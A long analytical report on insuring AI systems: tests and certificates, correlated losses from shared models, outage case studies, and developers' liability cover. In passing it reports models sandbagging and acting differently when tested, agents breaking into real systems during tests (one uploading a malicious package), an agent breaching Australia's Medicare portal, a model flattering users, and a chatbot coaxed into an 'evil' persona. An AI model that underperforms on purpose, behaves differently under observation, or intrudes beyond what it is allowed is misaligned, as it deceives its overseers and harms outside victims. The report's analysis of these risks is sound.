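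Some models also behave differently in tests. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes experiments in which models did worse in evaluations than in other settings, a pattern known as sandbagging. If a model hid its ability to break into computers, an insurer would underestimate the damage it could do. A model that was more careful during tests than in ordinary use would make the error rate look too low. Testers can reduce the problem by using real customers' questions, which should be harder to distinguish from normal work, but they cannot be sure they have removed it.

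Tests can miss problems even without such behaviour. The same report cites a study in which language models adjusted to sound warmer became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, while their benchmark scores stayed similar. A company might make such a change to please its customers and not think to tell its insurer.

### Who sets the standard and runs the tests?

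Underwriters can save work by relying on a certificate, but certificates differ in what they require. Trout and colleagues compare how four standards and frameworks treat hallucinations. AIUC-1, AIUC's own standard for AI agents, requires specific safeguards and a third-party test. The American government's AI Risk Management Framework recommends safeguards but doesn't require them. STAR for AI, from a cloud security organisation, has only a general control for checking outputs. The international standard ISO 42001 calls for companies to define and document how they check their systems but doesn't mention hallucinations, so a company could follow it and still have a chatbot that is wrong 5% of the time.

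The AIUC authors disclose their conflict of interest. The comparison rates AIUC-1 higher on detail but describes the standard as burdensome and prone to change.

AIUC's business model raises a larger conflict because the company offers standards, audits and insurance together, as Fortune (2025) reported when it launched. According to Schellman, the first accredited auditor for AIUC-1, AIUC helps the customer fix gaps and runs the technical tests, and Schellman then carries out the certification audit independently. Sensiba, another auditor, says that auditors review the agent's code, settings and logs, and that the agent must face thousands of hostile prompts before it can receive a certificate. Both firms sell these audits, so they too benefit if companies value the certificate.

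Joerg Proeve, an insurance consultant, argues in Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage* that test data are not independent when the evaluator is also the insurer. Trout and colleagues see this as an advantage, because an insurer that approves a dangerous system has to pay the claims. German insurers own the certifier VdS for a similar reason. But other insurers bear the losses on AIUC's policies. If AIUC earns its income mainly from sales, it has less reason to fail a customer than the insurer covering the losses. That insurer could protect itself by having someone else repeat a sample of the tests, or by tying AIUC's pay to the claims.

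Proeve adds that insurers sometimes prefer not to look for weaknesses. Proeve learned at a cyber insurance firm that an insurer may face a claim itself if it finds a weakness in a client's network and does nothing about it.

### Do test results predict claims?

Nobody has publicly shown that test results predict an AI system's losses. Proeve looked for a demonstration that some measurable feature of an AI system predicts how often losses occur and how much they cost, and found none. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* notes that no histories of settled claims for AI agents exist yet. The claims that Berger described came from models with narrow tasks. Outsiders don't have Munich Re's detailed results, so they cannot compare its estimates with what it paid.

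The closest evidence is about how often AI systems fail rather than about insurance claims. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) tested OpenAI models on samples of real users' requests and compared the results with how often the models misbehaved after release. When the rate of a type of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from the previous model, the simulation predicted the direction of change correctly 92% of the time. For GPT-5.4, the researchers made the forecast before they knew the outcome. When rates changed less, the previous model's rate was often the better predictor, and the simulation had the smaller error in only three of nine categories. An insurer could reasonably use past failure rates while a system is stable and rely more on new tests after a major update.

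Estimating the financial loss from failures is harder, because the same failure costs different customers different amounts. Deleting a file in a test environment costs almost nothing, while deleting a bank's payment records could cost millions. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* proposes to price each task using the agent's log of actions and the value of what the agent could damage. On a simulated set of customers, charging everyone who used the same product the same price produced an average pricing error of $17,700 per task, and this method reduced it to $569. But the paper's own rules determined the simulated losses, so the result shows that the method can recover those rules but doesn't show that it would predict real claims.

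The paper also tested its risk score on 5,000 real logs of coding agents. When one failed run and one successful run are picked at random, the score ranks the failed run riskier about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. That may help an underwriter sort customers, but it is far from a reliable estimate of each customer's losses.

Trout and colleagues offer evidence from cyber insurance, where the best quarter of large insurers had an average loss ratio of 29% over several years, more than 20 percentage points below the market. They attribute much of the gap to better technical checks and help with security. But they identify the best insurers by their loss ratios, so a gap would appear even if all insurers were equally skilled and some were lucky. A stronger test would rank insurers by the quality of their checks and then compare their claims.

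AI insurers could run that kind of test on their own customers. Suppose 2% of customers with poor test results make a claim each year, and 1% of those with good results. An insurer would need about 2,300 policies in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference after one year. Armilla has evaluated more than 500 AI systems, according to Proeve. Several sellers would probably have to combine their results, and would need to record test scores the same way before the claims arrived.

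## What if one model fails for thousands of customers at once?

Testing one company's chatbot can show how often it fails, but not whether a competitor's chatbot would fail on the same day. Many chatbots run on the same few models. Trout and colleagues report that three providers, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, account for more than 80% of the market for models that businesses access through programming interfaces. An insurer with 10,000 AI customers may therefore have far fewer than 10,000 separate risks.

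Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon has said that insurers cannot afford a provider's mistake that "ends up as 1,000 or 10,000 losses". *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, quotes him and argues that this fear explains why insurers offer so little cover.

### The same pool with one shared cause

The 10,000 warehouse policies each have a 1% yearly chance of a €1 million loss. If those losses all came from one AI model that every policyholder used, there would be no losses in 99 years out of 100, and in the other year all 10,000 policyholders would lose €1 million each.

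Expected claims are still €100 million a year (1% × €10 billion). But claims in a 1-in-200 year are now €10 billion instead of €126 million, so the insurer needs €9.9 billion of capital. At 8%, that capital costs €792 million a year, or €79,200 per policy. Before expenses, the premium rises from about €10,200 to about €89,000. An insurer with a single warehouse would have to charge the same, so pooling 10,000 policies no longer lowers the premium.

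Spreading customers across providers helps somewhat. If the policyholders divide equally among three models that fail independently, the insurer in effect has a pool of three risks. If each model fails in one year out of 100, a 1-in-200 year costs about €3.3 billion and the capital charge falls to about €25,900.

Most real pools lie somewhere between full independence and total dependence. Write *ρ* for the correlation between any two policies' losses, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always happen together. The earlier formula then gains a term:

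standard deviation of the total = *L* × √(*n* × *p* × (1 − *p*) × (1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*))

With 10,000 policies and a correlation of only 0.01, the last bracket is about 101, so the standard deviation rises tenfold, from €9.95 million to about €100 million. Comparing two customers wouldn't reveal such a weak correlation, but the pool contains about 50 million pairs. Selling more policies barely helps. With a million policies, the standard deviation would still be about 99.5% of the expected total, compared with 1% if the losses were independent.

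Even the correlation does not determine how much capital the insurer needs. Suppose a shared failure makes about 8% of customers claim in one year out of 50, and about 0.86% claim in every other year. The correlation is 0.01. It is also about 0.01 if all customers fail together once in 10,000 years and otherwise fail independently. The expected total is €100 million in every row of this table:

| How losses are linked | 1-in-200 total | Capital charge per policy | Premium before expenses |
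|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | €126 million | €205 | €10,200 |
| 8% fail in one year out of 50 | €814 million | €5,700 | €15,700 |
| All fail once in 10,000 years | €125 million | €200 | €10,200 |
| All fail once in 100 years | €10 billion | €79,200 | €89,200 |

The third row looks as safe as the first only because the 1-in-200 measure leaves out rarer events. The insurer would still owe €10 billion if the failure happened. To set a price, it has to work out which events could affect many customers, how many each would affect and how often each would happen.

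### How one cause reaches many customers

A faulty update can reach every user of a model without any of them changing anything. In 2025 OpenAI made GPT-4o more agreeable, then reversed the change a week later because the model had begun to flatter users and reinforce their delusions. Users noticed that change quickly, but if an update made a model slightly worse at reading medical notes, the model might give wrong answers for months before anyone realized the errors had a common cause.

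An outage is easier to notice and to prepare for. Trout and colleagues report that most application developers keep a backup with another provider, ready to take over. But the two providers may rent computers from the same company, since Amazon, Microsoft and Google supply roughly 60% of cloud computing. A company can avoid a provider's outages by running the model inside its own network. The reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter points out in *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that the company would still share any defect in the model with other users.

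A political decision can also take a model off the market. *AI Catastrophe Risk*, by Laux, Anderson and Tenenbaum, describes how Anthropic's Fable 5 was on sale for three days in June 2026 before the US government forced its withdrawal. It returned on July 1. A business that had rebuilt its product around the model would have needed a replacement for weeks, and insurance against system failures might not cover losses from a government order.

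A shared security flaw exposes many companies to the same attacker. Researchers found one that could have leaked customer data from every agent built on Salesforce's Agentforce. According to Trout and colleagues, researchers have found most known flaws of this kind before anyone exploited them at scale. But companies now have less time to repair them. CSIS cites an estimate by Gallagher Re that the time between a flaw's disclosure and its first use by attackers fell from more than two years in 2018 to about 10 hours in 2026. Laux and colleagues at the modelling firm CyberCube add that AI coding tools may lead more companies, including those whose products contain no AI, to use the same code libraries and so share the same flaws.

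A court ruling can raise claims without any change in the technology. If a country's highest court made companies strictly liable for their chatbots' advice, customers of all three providers would owe more at once, including for advice they had already given. Having a backup model wouldn't protect them. An insurer could limit this risk by selling in several countries, since a German ruling doesn't bind an American court.

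AI agents may also set off failures in one another. In early 2023 people coaxed Microsoft's Bing chatbot into an "evil" persona and posted the results online. The chatbot then found those posts when it searched the web, which made the persona easier to bring out. In a later experiment, two agents recognized a scam, but each took the other's agreement as confirmation and became overconfident that their system was safe. Neither case caused a large loss. Trout and colleagues doubt that more than fifty people worldwide study such failures full-time, so an underwriter has little research to consult.

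### How insurers model a shared failure

Insurers usually estimate ordinary losses from past claims and use a separate catastrophe model for correlated ones, as Moody's *Multi-Client Targeted Attacks* explains. Guy Carpenter's *Outlook on AI Driven Systemic Risks* (2024) describes the three parts of CyberCube's model: how often an event happens, which companies it affects (its footprint), and how much each loses.

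Suppose an insurer models an outage at an AI provider. Of the insurer's 10,000 customers, 3,000 use the provider, and 1,000 of those have no working backup. Each of the 1,000 normally has revenue of €100,000 a day and a gross margin of 40%. An outage halves that revenue, so each loses €20,000 of gross profit a day. Each policy starts to pay after a 12-hour waiting period.

- A one-day outage leaves half a day of insured loss, or €10,000 per customer and €10 million in total.
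- A six-day outage leaves five and a half days, or €110,000 per customer and €110 million in total.

The second outage is six times as long as the first but costs the insurer eleven times as much. If the insurer expects the first once in 20 years and the second once in 200, the first adds €500,000 to its expected yearly claims and the second adds €550,000, which together come to €105 per policy. A full model repeats this calculation for thousands of possible events.

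The footprint is the hardest part to estimate for AI. Laux and colleagues note that an outside scan can show that a company uses Claude, but can't easily show whether it uses Claude to write birthday messages or to approve loans. Questionnaires help, but the answers soon go out of date. If the insurer in the example has underestimated how many customers lack a backup, and the true number is 2,000, every loss in the model doubles.

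Published loss figures still come from cloud and malware scenarios. In July 2026 Trout and colleagues asked modelling firms to start work on AI scenarios with estimates of probable maximum loss. Laux and colleagues have since published a framework that sorts AI events into six families, including wrong outputs, harmful automated decisions and supply chain failures, but it gives no loss figures.

Estimates of the losses from a cloud outage depend heavily on the assumptions. In a scenario from Lloyd's and the modelling firm AIR, a top cloud provider goes offline in the United States for three to six days. Verisk's *Failure of a Top Cloud Service Provider Could Cost US Economy* puts the economic loss at $15 billion and the insured loss at up to $3 billion. Guy Carpenter and CyberCube estimated $14.3 billion in insured losses from a long cloud outage, nearly five times as much, according to Claims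 Journal's *Catastrophe Scenarios Highlight Need to Better Understand Cyber Risk* (2019). They used a hypothetical $2.6 billion portfolio with standard policy terms. Lost business made up 92% of the insured loss, so the length of the outage matters a great deal.

AIR gives a 95% confidence interval of $11 billion to $19 billion for the economic loss in its scenario. The range describes the uncertainty within that scenario, so it is little help in judging whether a real outage would last four hours or four weeks.

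Malware could do comparable damage. Moody's *Unraveling the Complexity of Cyber Risk* estimates that a 1-in-200-year attack with data-destroying software would cost insurers more than $14 billion in the United States alone. That exceeds the $11.9 billion in premiums that cyber insurers collected worldwide in 2022.

Some modellers avoid putting a probability on such events. The Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies' *Managing Cyber Insurance Accumulation Risk* (2020) presents its scenarios as stress tests rather than forecasts. An insurer can use a stress test to check whether it would survive a six-day outage, but it needs an estimate of how often such outages happen to decide what to charge for covering one.

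### What CrowdStrike and Amazon's outage cost insurers

In July 2024 the security firm CrowdStrike sent an update with 21 input fields to software built to take 20, and Windows computers crashed around the world. Parametrix, which sells insurance against cloud outages, estimated American losses at more than $5 billion, according to Actuarial Review's *Amazon AWS and Microsoft AFD Outages*. Trout and colleagues put them in the tens of billions.

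Insurers paid much less, an estimated $400 million to $1.5 billion. Even the higher figure is about 9% of the roughly $16 billion in yearly cyber premiums. CyberCube's *Cyber Insurance in the Age of Claude Mythos* gives a 25% chance that the loss ratio (claims as a share of premiums) will exceed an insurer's plan by 10 percentage points. By that standard, one of the largest software failures in history added no more to cyber insurers' losses than an ordinary bad year would.

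Waiting periods help explain the gap between what companies lose and what insurers pay. On 20 October 2025, a failure in one region of Amazon's cloud cost American companies between $500 million and $650 million, according to Insurance Edge's *Parametrix Estimates AWS Outage Costs* (2025). The trade publication Artemis reports that CyberCube first estimated the loss at between $38 million and $581 million, and Insurance Journal (2025) puts the likely insured loss at about $40 million.

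Disagreement over how long the outage lasted may explain part of that range. Parametrix measured two critical phases that together took about ten hours, while CyberCube counted 15 to 16 hours of disruption. Most waiting periods were between 8 and 12 hours. A customer with a 12-hour waiting period would be paid nothing for a ten-hour outage, but would be paid for three or four hours of lost income if the outage lasted 15 or 16 hours.

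Both failures were also reversible, since engineers could repair the software and most businesses could resume work. Actuarial Review cites the researcher Tom Johansmeyer's argument that reversibility makes the maximum loss from cyber risks lower than from other systemic risks. The argument applies well to an AI outage but less well to wrong answers. Restoring last month's model does not cure a patient who received the wrong drug, or fully repair the reputation of someone the model falsely accused of a crime.

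CSIS goes further and argues that cyber losses stay within the systems of individual organisations, while losses from a shared model have no such limit. The CrowdStrike outage, which CSIS cites as a precedent, contradicts the claim about cyber losses. The claim about shared models is too strong, because companies use the same model for different things. A defect in how a model calculates drug doses could injure patients at hundreds of hospitals without costing a law firm using the same model anything.

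### What the contract leaves with the customer

Insurers can limit how much they pay when a provider fails. The simplest tool is an aggregate limit, which caps what one policy pays in a year. It does not cap what 10,000 policies pay together, so insurers may add a much lower sublimit for failures of outside providers.

Suppose the insurer in the example adds a sublimit that reduces cover for the shared failure from €1 million to €50,000 per customer. It would then owe €500 million in the bad year instead of €10 billion, and each customer would bear €950,000. The premium before expenses would fall to about €4,460, but the expected payout would be only €500. The sublimit would protect the insurer from ruin, but customers would still pay almost nine times the expected payout, so each euro of cover would cost the same as before.

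An exclusion for provider failures leaves the whole loss with the customer. Trout and colleagues recommend such an exclusion for now, and it would apply to outages, hallucinations and other defects that originate in the underlying model. This limits how much an insurer can lose when one model fails for many customers, but a broad exclusion would remove much of what buyers want from an AI policy. Customers can't easily recover the money from the model provider either, because providers' standard contracts tend to shift liability to their customers, according to research that CSIS cites.

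The exclusion is also hard to apply. If an energy supplier's chatbot quotes the wrong tariff, the model may have invented the number or the supplier may have given it an old price list. Trout and colleagues suggest that claims handlers ask the underlying model the same question without the supplier's additions, and check which documents the chatbot used. They can do this only if the supplier kept good records.

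Some insurers avoid the problem by limiting which customers they cover. For example, AXA XL's generative AI extension does not cover companies that use outside services such as ChatGPT, according to CSIS. This restriction excludes most small businesses.

Aggregation clauses decide whether several losses count as one. Suppose a policy has a deductible of €50,000 per claim, a limit of €1 million per claim and a limit of €5 million per year. A chatbot's repeated mistake then leads to one of two sets of claims:

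| Claims | Insurer pays if they are separate | Insurer pays if they count as one |
|---|---|---|
| 200 claims of €20,000 | Nothing | €1 million |
| 10 claims of €800,000 | €5 million | €1 million |

The clause helps the customer in the first case because each of the 200 claims falls below the deductible. In the second case, it costs the customer €4 million. Courts have traditionally looked at whether losses were close together in time and place, but that test is of little use when a chatbot repeats an error in twenty countries over three months. Trout and colleagues suggest specifying in the contract what links losses, for example by stating whether similar errors from one bad dataset count as a single loss.

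Insurers and reinsurers face the same question. If a faulty update causes 1,000 policyholders to claim €100,000 each, the insurer owes €100 million. A reinsurance contract that covers losses above €20 million per event would pay the insurer €80 million if the update counts as one event, and nothing if each claim counts as a separate event. A similar dispute over billions of dollars followed the attacks of September 11, 2001, when insurers and the group that had leased the Twin Towers disagreed about whether the attacks were one event or two.

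### Is accumulation still small?

Despite their warnings, Trout and colleagues describe accumulation risk from AI as "currently low" or manageable through exclusions. They argue that most AI systems still do narrow jobs and that the insurance market is too young for one failure to spread across many policies. Providers run several families of models with different weaknesses, and frequent updates remove old flaws before they can cause years of hidden damage. So far, attacks that could spread across most AI agents exist only as research demonstrations, and none has caused a major loss.

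A survey by the Lloyd's Market Association also suggests moderate concern. Respondents rated AI loss scenarios in professional indemnity, accident and health, and cyber insurance as "plausible", the middle of a five-point scale. They considered a product recall caused by AI highly unlikely. But they were rating whether AI errors could lead to claims at all, not whether thousands of claims would arrive together.

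The claim that accumulation is low is convincing for the few policies that name AI, since these have modest limits and few buyers, but it is much weaker for other policies. Trout and colleagues themselves estimate that in March 2026 more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in policies that do not mention AI. Those policies have no AI sublimits or provider exclusions, and insurers set their limits with other risks in mind. Where an exclusion applies, the insurer's accumulation is small, but its customers still face the same failure.

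As with cyber catastrophes, a few years without a disaster are weak evidence that one is unlikely. Backups are better evidence of safety, but they work mainly against outages, because a company will not switch providers over a wrong answer nobody has noticed. And if a large provider goes down, its customers' requests move to competitors, which may lack the capacity to handle them.

Trout and colleagues want insurers to track which models, clouds and tools their customers' agents depend on, which they say nobody does systematically. An insurer could start with its existing cyber and liability customers and add up the policy limits of all those whose agents depend on the same model. The total would be the most it could have to pay if that model failed, though it would not measure how likely a failure is.

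## Can the developers of frontier models buy enough cover?

When a model fails for thousands of customers, some of them will try to recover their losses from its developer. A developer also faces claims from people who never chose to use its products, such as authors whose books it copied. Developers can insure many ordinary claims, but their reported cover is far too small for claims in the billions.

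### What OpenAI and Anthropic have bought

In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had obtained up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks with help from the broker Aon. One of the newspaper's sources put the figure much lower, but according to Insurance Journal, all of them thought the cover fell far short of the multibillion-dollar claims OpenAI might face. Aon's Kevin Kalinich said insurers lacked "enough capacity" for model providers. Aon earns money by arranging insurance, so it has little reason to understate how much a client can buy.

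The $300 million is six times the highest limit AIUC advertises for AI agents, but it would have paid only a fifth of Anthropic's copyright settlement.

Anthropic warns in its *Form S-1* (2026), filed on 26 October to sell shares to the public, that its current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" (reported in Zeballos-Roig, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*, 2026). It adds that one insurer, or even the whole industry, may lack the capacity or expertise to cover a severe incident (reported in EconoTimes, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*, 2026).

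Companies write such warnings broadly, partly so that shareholders cannot later complain that they weren't warned. The filing's mention of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" is therefore weak evidence of how likely Anthropic thinks those risks are. Its remarks on insurance are more reliable, because a company knows what insurers have offered it.

Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, notes two further disclosures. Anthropic's directors' and officers' insurance is becoming more expensive, and the company has given uncapped indemnities, which are promises to pay certain losses for someone else without limit. If 2,000 customers with such a promise each lost a $1 million lawsuit over the same model, the developer would owe $2 billion. Liability policies often exclude debts that a company owes only because it promised to pay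 them.

Smaller claims are less of a problem. Trout reports that business customers practically require developers to carry general liability and cyber insurance, and that in 2025 brokers expected existing policies to cover most of the AI losses seen so far. That could change as exclusions spread. The law firm Fenwick warns that insurers are narrowing AI cover separately in cyber, technology, directors' and employment policies, so a claim may not be covered by any of them.

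### Self-insurance and captives

OpenAI has considered "self-insurance", which means setting aside investors' money to pay claims. It has also discussed setting up a captive, an insurance company owned by the business it insures. Briefly's *Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms* mentions Microsoft and Meta in connection with captives too.

A captive does not by itself move risk outside the group. Suppose a developer puts $500 million into a captive and a court orders the developer to pay $2 billion. The captive pays $500 million and the developer pays the other $1.5 billion, so the owners lose $2 billion, just as they would without the captive. But a captive can move some of the risk outside the group by buying reinsurance. Its money is also legally separate from the developer's, so victims may be able to collect it even if the developer goes bankrupt.

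Self-insurance also costs money. Suppose a developer has a 2% yearly chance of a $1 billion loss, which is an expected loss of $20 million a year. If it sets aside the full $1 billion and its investors want a yearly return 8 percentage points higher than safe investments pay, the reserve costs them $80 million a year, or $100 million with the expected loss. An insurer that also held the full $1 billion, and spent a quarter of the premium on expenses, would have to charge about $133 million. If the insurer could pool the risk with unrelated risks and hold only $250 million for it, it could charge about $53 million. Insurance is therefore attractive to a rich developer mainly when the insurer covers many other risks that would not cause losses at the same time.

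Naik (2026) reports in *AI Data Centers Are on Track to Fuel 'Explosive' Growth* that captives are growing quickly in the AI industry, but these captives insure the physical risks of data centres, such as damage to buildings. That cover does not compensate people harmed by the models running there.

### Where the $20 billion ceiling comes from

Trout estimates that no company could buy more than about $20 billion of cover in total. The largest single property and liability policies, for airlines and nuclear operators, appear to have limits in the low billions, but some companies hold several.

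As a check, Trout looks at the whole American property and liability market. Insurers there have about $1.1 trillion of surplus, the capital left after subtracting what they owe, and collect about $0.9 trillion in premiums a year. If the average premium is 2% to 3% of the policy limit, the limits of all policies add up to between $30 trillion and $45 trillion. Trout also says the total is probably no more than ten times the surplus, or $11 trillion. These two figures conflict, but the $20 billion estimate doesn't depend on either, since it comes from the largest policies already on the market.

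The $20 billion figure is an estimate of the cover insurers provide to industries they have known for decades, so it is better read as an upper limit than as a forecast for AI. OpenAI's reported cover was 1.5% of that amount. If no insurer would risk more than $100 million on one developer, a $20 billion programme would need at least 200 insurers. Trout and colleagues think insurers could offer AI policies with limits in the billions by 2030, but only if they work together on data, standards and catastrophe models.

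Price might not be the main obstacle. Holding the full $20 billion in capital would cost insurers $1.6 billion a year at 8%, before expenses and expected claims. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). A developer of that size could probably pay for the cover if it found enough insurers willing to sell it.

The same insurers would also have to cover its competitors. If five developers each bought $20 billion of cover, the total would be $100 billion, about 9% of the American surplus, which already backs policies on homes, cars and factories. A single copyright ruling could produce claims against all five.

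### Which developers could pay $20 billion themselves?

Trout used the $20 billion figure to ask which developers would be "judgment-proof", meaning unable to pay the damages they might owe. Like the AI operator with €2 million that might cause €20 million of harm, such a company has too little reason to prevent the largest accidents.

Trout's answer was no for Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, each with assets in the hundreds of billions, and probably yes for many start-ups. Trout was unsure about OpenAI and thought that Anthropic might be able to raise the money from investors. But these judgements rest on figures from mid-2025, and some are badly out of date:

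| Developer | Trout's figures | Newer figures |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yearly revenue of about $2 billion, valuation of about $60 billion | $16.3 billion of revenue in the first half of 2026, valuation of $965 billion in May |
| OpenAI | $3.7 billion of revenue in 2024, valuation of $300 billion | Valuation of $852 billion in March 2026, after raising $122 billion |
| xAI | Yearly revenue of about $100 million, valuation of $80 billion | Now owned by SpaceX |

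In October 2025 Semafor reported that Anthropic had raised $32 billion in total. A year later, according to Mowshowitz, it had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand. Anthropic reported a loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, but Mowshowitz explains that the loss came from revaluing notes as the company's share price rose, and that its cash flow was positive. Anthropic could now pay $20 billion and have $111 billion left.

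A developer may spend its cash before it has to compensate victims. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. Suppose a court orders a developer to pay victims $20 billion when it has only $30 billion left and also owes suppliers $80 billion. If all creditors rank equally, each receives 30% of what it is owed, so the victims receive $6 billion.

A high valuation is even less dependable than cash. A developer can sell shares to pay damages after an accident, but the accident might also drive away investors.

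Trout counted Elon Musk's wealth as a reason to expect that xAI, which Musk founded, could pay. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) names SpaceX as xAI's owner, so xAI now has a large parent company too. But courts normally let creditors collect only from the company that owes the debt. Musk or SpaceX could choose to rescue xAI, but victims could not count on it.

Trout's conclusion probably still holds for small developers. In 2025 Mistral's annual revenue was about $30 million and Cohere's was about $100 million, so a $20 billion liability would have been hundreds of times either company's revenue.

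### Weil and Trout on the judgment-proof problem

According to Trout, the legal scholar Gabriel Weil regards judgment-proofness as the main distortion of AI developers' incentives. Trout once agreed, but now thinks other distortions are at least as important. Developers are racing for market share, and research on preventing rare disasters gives them little advantage over their rivals. An accident at one company would damage the reputation of all of them. Founders may also be overconfident.

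Trout doubts that the chief executives of OpenAI and xAI would behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash in case of a major accident. This is an intuition rather than evidence. Anthropic now holds more than $80 billion, but so much else about the company has changed that nobody could isolate the money's effect on its caution.

The choice of $20 billion also affects the answer. Suppose a developer has a 1% chance each year of causing $20 billion of harm and a 0.1% chance of causing $2 trillion. The expected harm is $200 million plus $2 billion, or $2.2 billion a year. The next table shows how much of that $2.2 billion victims could expect to recover if the developer were liable for all of it.

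| Developer's own funds | Without insurance | With $20 billion of insurance on top |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 0.5% | 10% |
| $131 billion | 15% | 16% |

The richer developer could pay for the smaller accident, but 85% of the expected harm would fall on other people. Weil's concern is justified if much of the danger lies in disasters too large for the developer to pay for. But Trout is right that commercial insurance would do little to correct this problem for a company with $131 billion. It could do much more for a small developer.

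They also disagree about which part of a loss insurance should cover. Suppose a developer with $10 billion buys a $20 billion policy and causes $15 billion of harm. If the deductible is $100 million, the developer pays that and the insurer pays the remaining $14.9 billion. Weil would prefer the policy to start only after the developer has used up its own assets, so the developer would pay $10 billion and the insurer $5 billion. Victims receive the full amount in both cases, but Weil's version reduces moral hazard because the developer has much more to lose. Trout replies that the fear of bankruptcy can distort a company's decisions too. If that effect is stronger, the first question should be whether to protect developers from financial distress.

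### When agents entered other people's systems

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not find out until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

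*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Meta and Google have confirmed that their models also entered real companies' systems during tests.

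An underwriter would first consider that the victims were outsiders, so no contract limited what they could claim from the developer. If the direct effects in Australia were as minor as the prime minister said, most of the cost may be for investigation and lawyers. But if an agent exposed the records of one million people in the same type of breach, and each record cost $150 to deal with, the bill would be $150 million, half of OpenAI's reported cover.

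Liability policies generally exclude harm that the policyholder intended or expected. The Claude models were trying to break in, but Anthropic thought the targets were simulated. An insurer would normally look at what the company intended, much as an employer's policy may cover an employee's deliberate wrongdoing if the employer neither wanted nor expected it. Courts have not settled how this applies to AI agents. A developer that knows about such an intrusion and runs the same test again without checking the connection will find it harder to call the next one an accident.

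It is surprisingly hard to say which policy would pay:

- General liability insurance probably would not, because stolen or altered data usually count as neither bodily injury nor property damage.
- Technology errors and omissions insurance might not, because an internal test may not count as a service for customers.
- Cyber insurance might not either, because the policyholder's model was the intruder rather than the victim, though Trout notes that some cyber policies might pay if an agent made somebody else's breach worse.

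Exclusions could remove the remaining cover. Berkley's absolute exclusion would bar all of these claims under any policy that contains it. Trout considers it almost certain that developers' existing policies exclude war-like acts, nuclear harm and the failure of critical infrastructure. The war exclusion should not apply, since no government is known to have directed the agents. The infrastructure exclusion probably would not apply to a breached data portal, but it could apply if an agent shut down a hospital network or a power grid.

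A low limit per claim may matter more. If an insurer traced several of Anthropic's incidents to the same misconfiguration, it could treat them as one claim and pay no more than that limit in total.

The reports are less useful for estimating frequency. Four intrusions in 1,000 test runs would suggest a much higher risk than four in a million. Fortune reported in October that OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, but that count also depends on how much a developer discloses. But the intrusions at four developers in one year suggest that an insurer covering all four would face correlated risks.

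The cause of the intrusions also matters for the price of cover. Anthropic can correct a misconfiguration, which should make intrusions during tests less frequent. But it also judged that the models had behaved badly, because they discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, though it found no attempt at concealment in the four cases. A better test network would not make agents working for customers less reckless.

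### What could an insurer learn about a developer?

Anthropic argued in its risk reports that, as of July 2026, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, which pursue aims their developer did not want. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, examined this claim in *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because of safeguards or training.

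An insurer should give that reason a lot of weight, because limited capabilities stop protecting anyone once the developer builds a stronger model. A sprinkler, by contrast, keeps working when the owner fills a warehouse with more valuable goods. An insurer that relied on METR's conclusion for a one-year policy might want the right to change the price or suspend cover when a more capable model arrives.

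METR also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that the methods would detect a higher risk. An insurer's premium could depend heavily on how many dangerous models an evaluation would catch. Suppose the insurer initially thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerously misaligned, and the evaluation never raises a false alarm. If the evaluation would catch 95% of dangerous models, a clean result reduces the chance to 0.005 ÷ 0.905, or about 0.6%. If it would catch only half, the chance falls to 0.05 ÷ 0.95, or about 5.3%. The evaluation would find no problem in either case, but the expected loss from misalignment would be almost ten times higher in the second.

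Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version of its report led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An insurer that used only the public report would probably have charged too little. Insurers can ask for confidential material before they quote, and refuse to sell cover without it.

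## Who could pay for a catastrophe too large for insurers?

An insurer would limit what it promised to pay even if it had read every confidential document about a developer. Money above that limit has to come from the developer, other companies, investors or taxpayers, or the victims go uncompensated. Governments and insurers have already had to decide who pays for nuclear accidents, dangerous drugs and terrorist attacks, and most proposals for AI borrow from one of those arrangements.

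### How large is too large?

The attacks of September 11, 2001 cost insurers $32.5 billion, out of about $80 billion in total damage. According to Trout, no earlier event had cost insurers more. Insurers paid, then excluded terrorism or sharply raised the price of covering it. Private insurance therefore comes under strain when losses reach somewhere in the tens of billions of dollars, especially if insurers never charged for the risk.

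COVID-19 caused losses far larger than insurers could have covered. Trout and colleagues estimate that its health-related losses in the United States alone were over $10 trillion, about nine times the surplus of all American property and liability insurers.

| Size of loss | Comparable event | Who could pay |
|---|---|---|
| Up to a few billion dollars | CrowdStrike's faulty update: up to $1.5 billion insured | Insurers |
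| Tens of billions | September 11: $32.5 billion insured | Insurers and reinsurers, who may then withdraw cover |
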